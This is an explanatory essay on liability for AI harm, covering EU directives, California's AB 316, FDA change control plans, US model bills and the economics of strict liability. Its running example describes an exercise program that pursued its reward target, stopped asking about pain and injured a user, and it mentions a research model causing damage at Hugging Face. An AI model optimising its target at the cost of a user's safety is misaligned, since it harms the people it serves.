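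In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back the AI Liability Directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called its withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, who had led Parliament's work on the omnibus for the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Stanciuc also reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability law to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap there, because a maker is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. For example, OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

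### American approaches

The United States has no national law like the directive, and product liability there is mostly state law. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much narrower than the directive. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI itself made the decision, but few courts would have accepted that argument anyway, since software can't be a defendant. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault. If the piano teacher sued for negligence in California, the program's seller couldn't defend itself by saying that the AI decided to raise the weight. It could still raise the more serious defense that nobody could have known the new version would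 stop asking about pain.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve updates to medical devices in advance. Since the law changed in late 2022, a manufacturer can ask it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes each intended change, explains how the company will develop and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

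If the exercise program were a medical device, its seller could have planned to let it raise weights faster, but would have had to state in advance which test results would show that this was safe. The seller could hardly have planned for another company to replace the model overnight, so it would have needed a contract that let it test each new version first. Such testing would have prevented the injury more reliably than any rule about compensation. But planning changes in advance suits products with a narrow purpose, because nobody can list every way an update might affect a general-purpose agent.

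Approval can also make it harder to sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices go through a less demanding review, which usually does not block such claims.

A federal discussion draft from late 2026, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, so it tends to miss the cases the draft is aimed at. The word "unintended" is difficult to interpret. Nobody intended to injure the piano teacher, but the program did what its target rewarded. If "unintended" covered only behaviour that departs from the developer's goals, a company that had chosen bad goals could escape liability.

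Other proposals concentrate liability on the developer. In July the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model state bill under which developers of the most advanced models would pay for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. According to the institute's summary, the bill exempts deployers and users, and cancels contracts that make others cover the developer's losses. A company that publishes its model's weights would also be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Under the European directive, a company that can no longer update copies of its model has a better chance of arguing that it is not responsible for a later defect.

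A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute is closer to the European approach. It would classify the AI models it covers as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model, and it would let courts hold several companies jointly liable.

### Whether companies should pay without fault

Critics of such rules usually object to their cost. The BDI's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), a lobbying entry by the federation of German industry, objects to extending the new law to software. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents Germany's states, pointed to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers. That burden may be heaviest for small firms. Januschewsky, who was about to release a first app to outside users, thinks the new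 rules matter more than the AI Act to small businesses that build software. The directive allows no cap on what a company may owe. It also removes the old exclusion of the first €500 of property damage, which is why the piano teacher can claim for her tablet.

Strict liability moves the cost of an injury from the injured person to a company, which can spread it across its customers or insure against it. Whether this deters useful products is a harder question. Suppose a company has taken every precaution worth its price, and its program still causes €200,000 worth of injuries a year. The program makes €150,000 a year in profit before any compensation. Under a negligence rule, the company pays nothing and keeps selling it. Under full strict liability, the company loses €50,000 a year and, if it can't raise its prices, withdraws the program.

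The withdrawal is good or bad depending on what customers gained beyond the price they paid:

customers gain €30,000: 150,000 + 30,000 − 200,000 = −€20,000

customers gain €300,000: 150,000 + 300,000 − 200,000 = +€250,000

In the first case, the program did more harm than good, and only strict liability would have removed it. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that a negligence rule gives companies a reason to be careful but no reason to consider whether they should engage in the activity at all. In the second case, strict liability removes a valuable program, because the company pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. This is the best argument against strict liability, and it is strongest for products such as medical AI, which can help many people who pay little for them.

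Supporters reply that the same rule has applied to other products for decades. Van Sparrentak told Parliament that if a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. The European Union expects clearer rules to encourage people to adopt AI, since people will know they can get compensation. Neither side has much evidence specific to AI yet. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can get insurance.

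Weil (2024) argues in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that developers of frontier AI should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. The case for strict liability is stronger when a court would struggle to assess the danger, because a jury can't easily judge how much testing of an unfamiliar system would have been reasonable. The developer knows the most about the risk, so it makes sense to put its own money at stake when it decides how much testing is enough. This works only up to the amount the company can pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more.

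Critics also object that strict liability has little to do with blame. A company may pay for a defect that no reasonable engineer would have caught, while a manager who ignored a warning pays nothing personally. The first point is weak, since compensation isn't a punishment, and people already pay for the damage their dogs do. The second is more serious, because a claimant who doesn't have to prove fault has less reason to find out who was at fault. The disclosure rules could reveal some of this, but they apply only once a case reaches court. If the program's seller offers the piano teacher €22,500 before then, she will probably take it, and nobody outside the company will learn who chose the target or whether anyone had objected to it.
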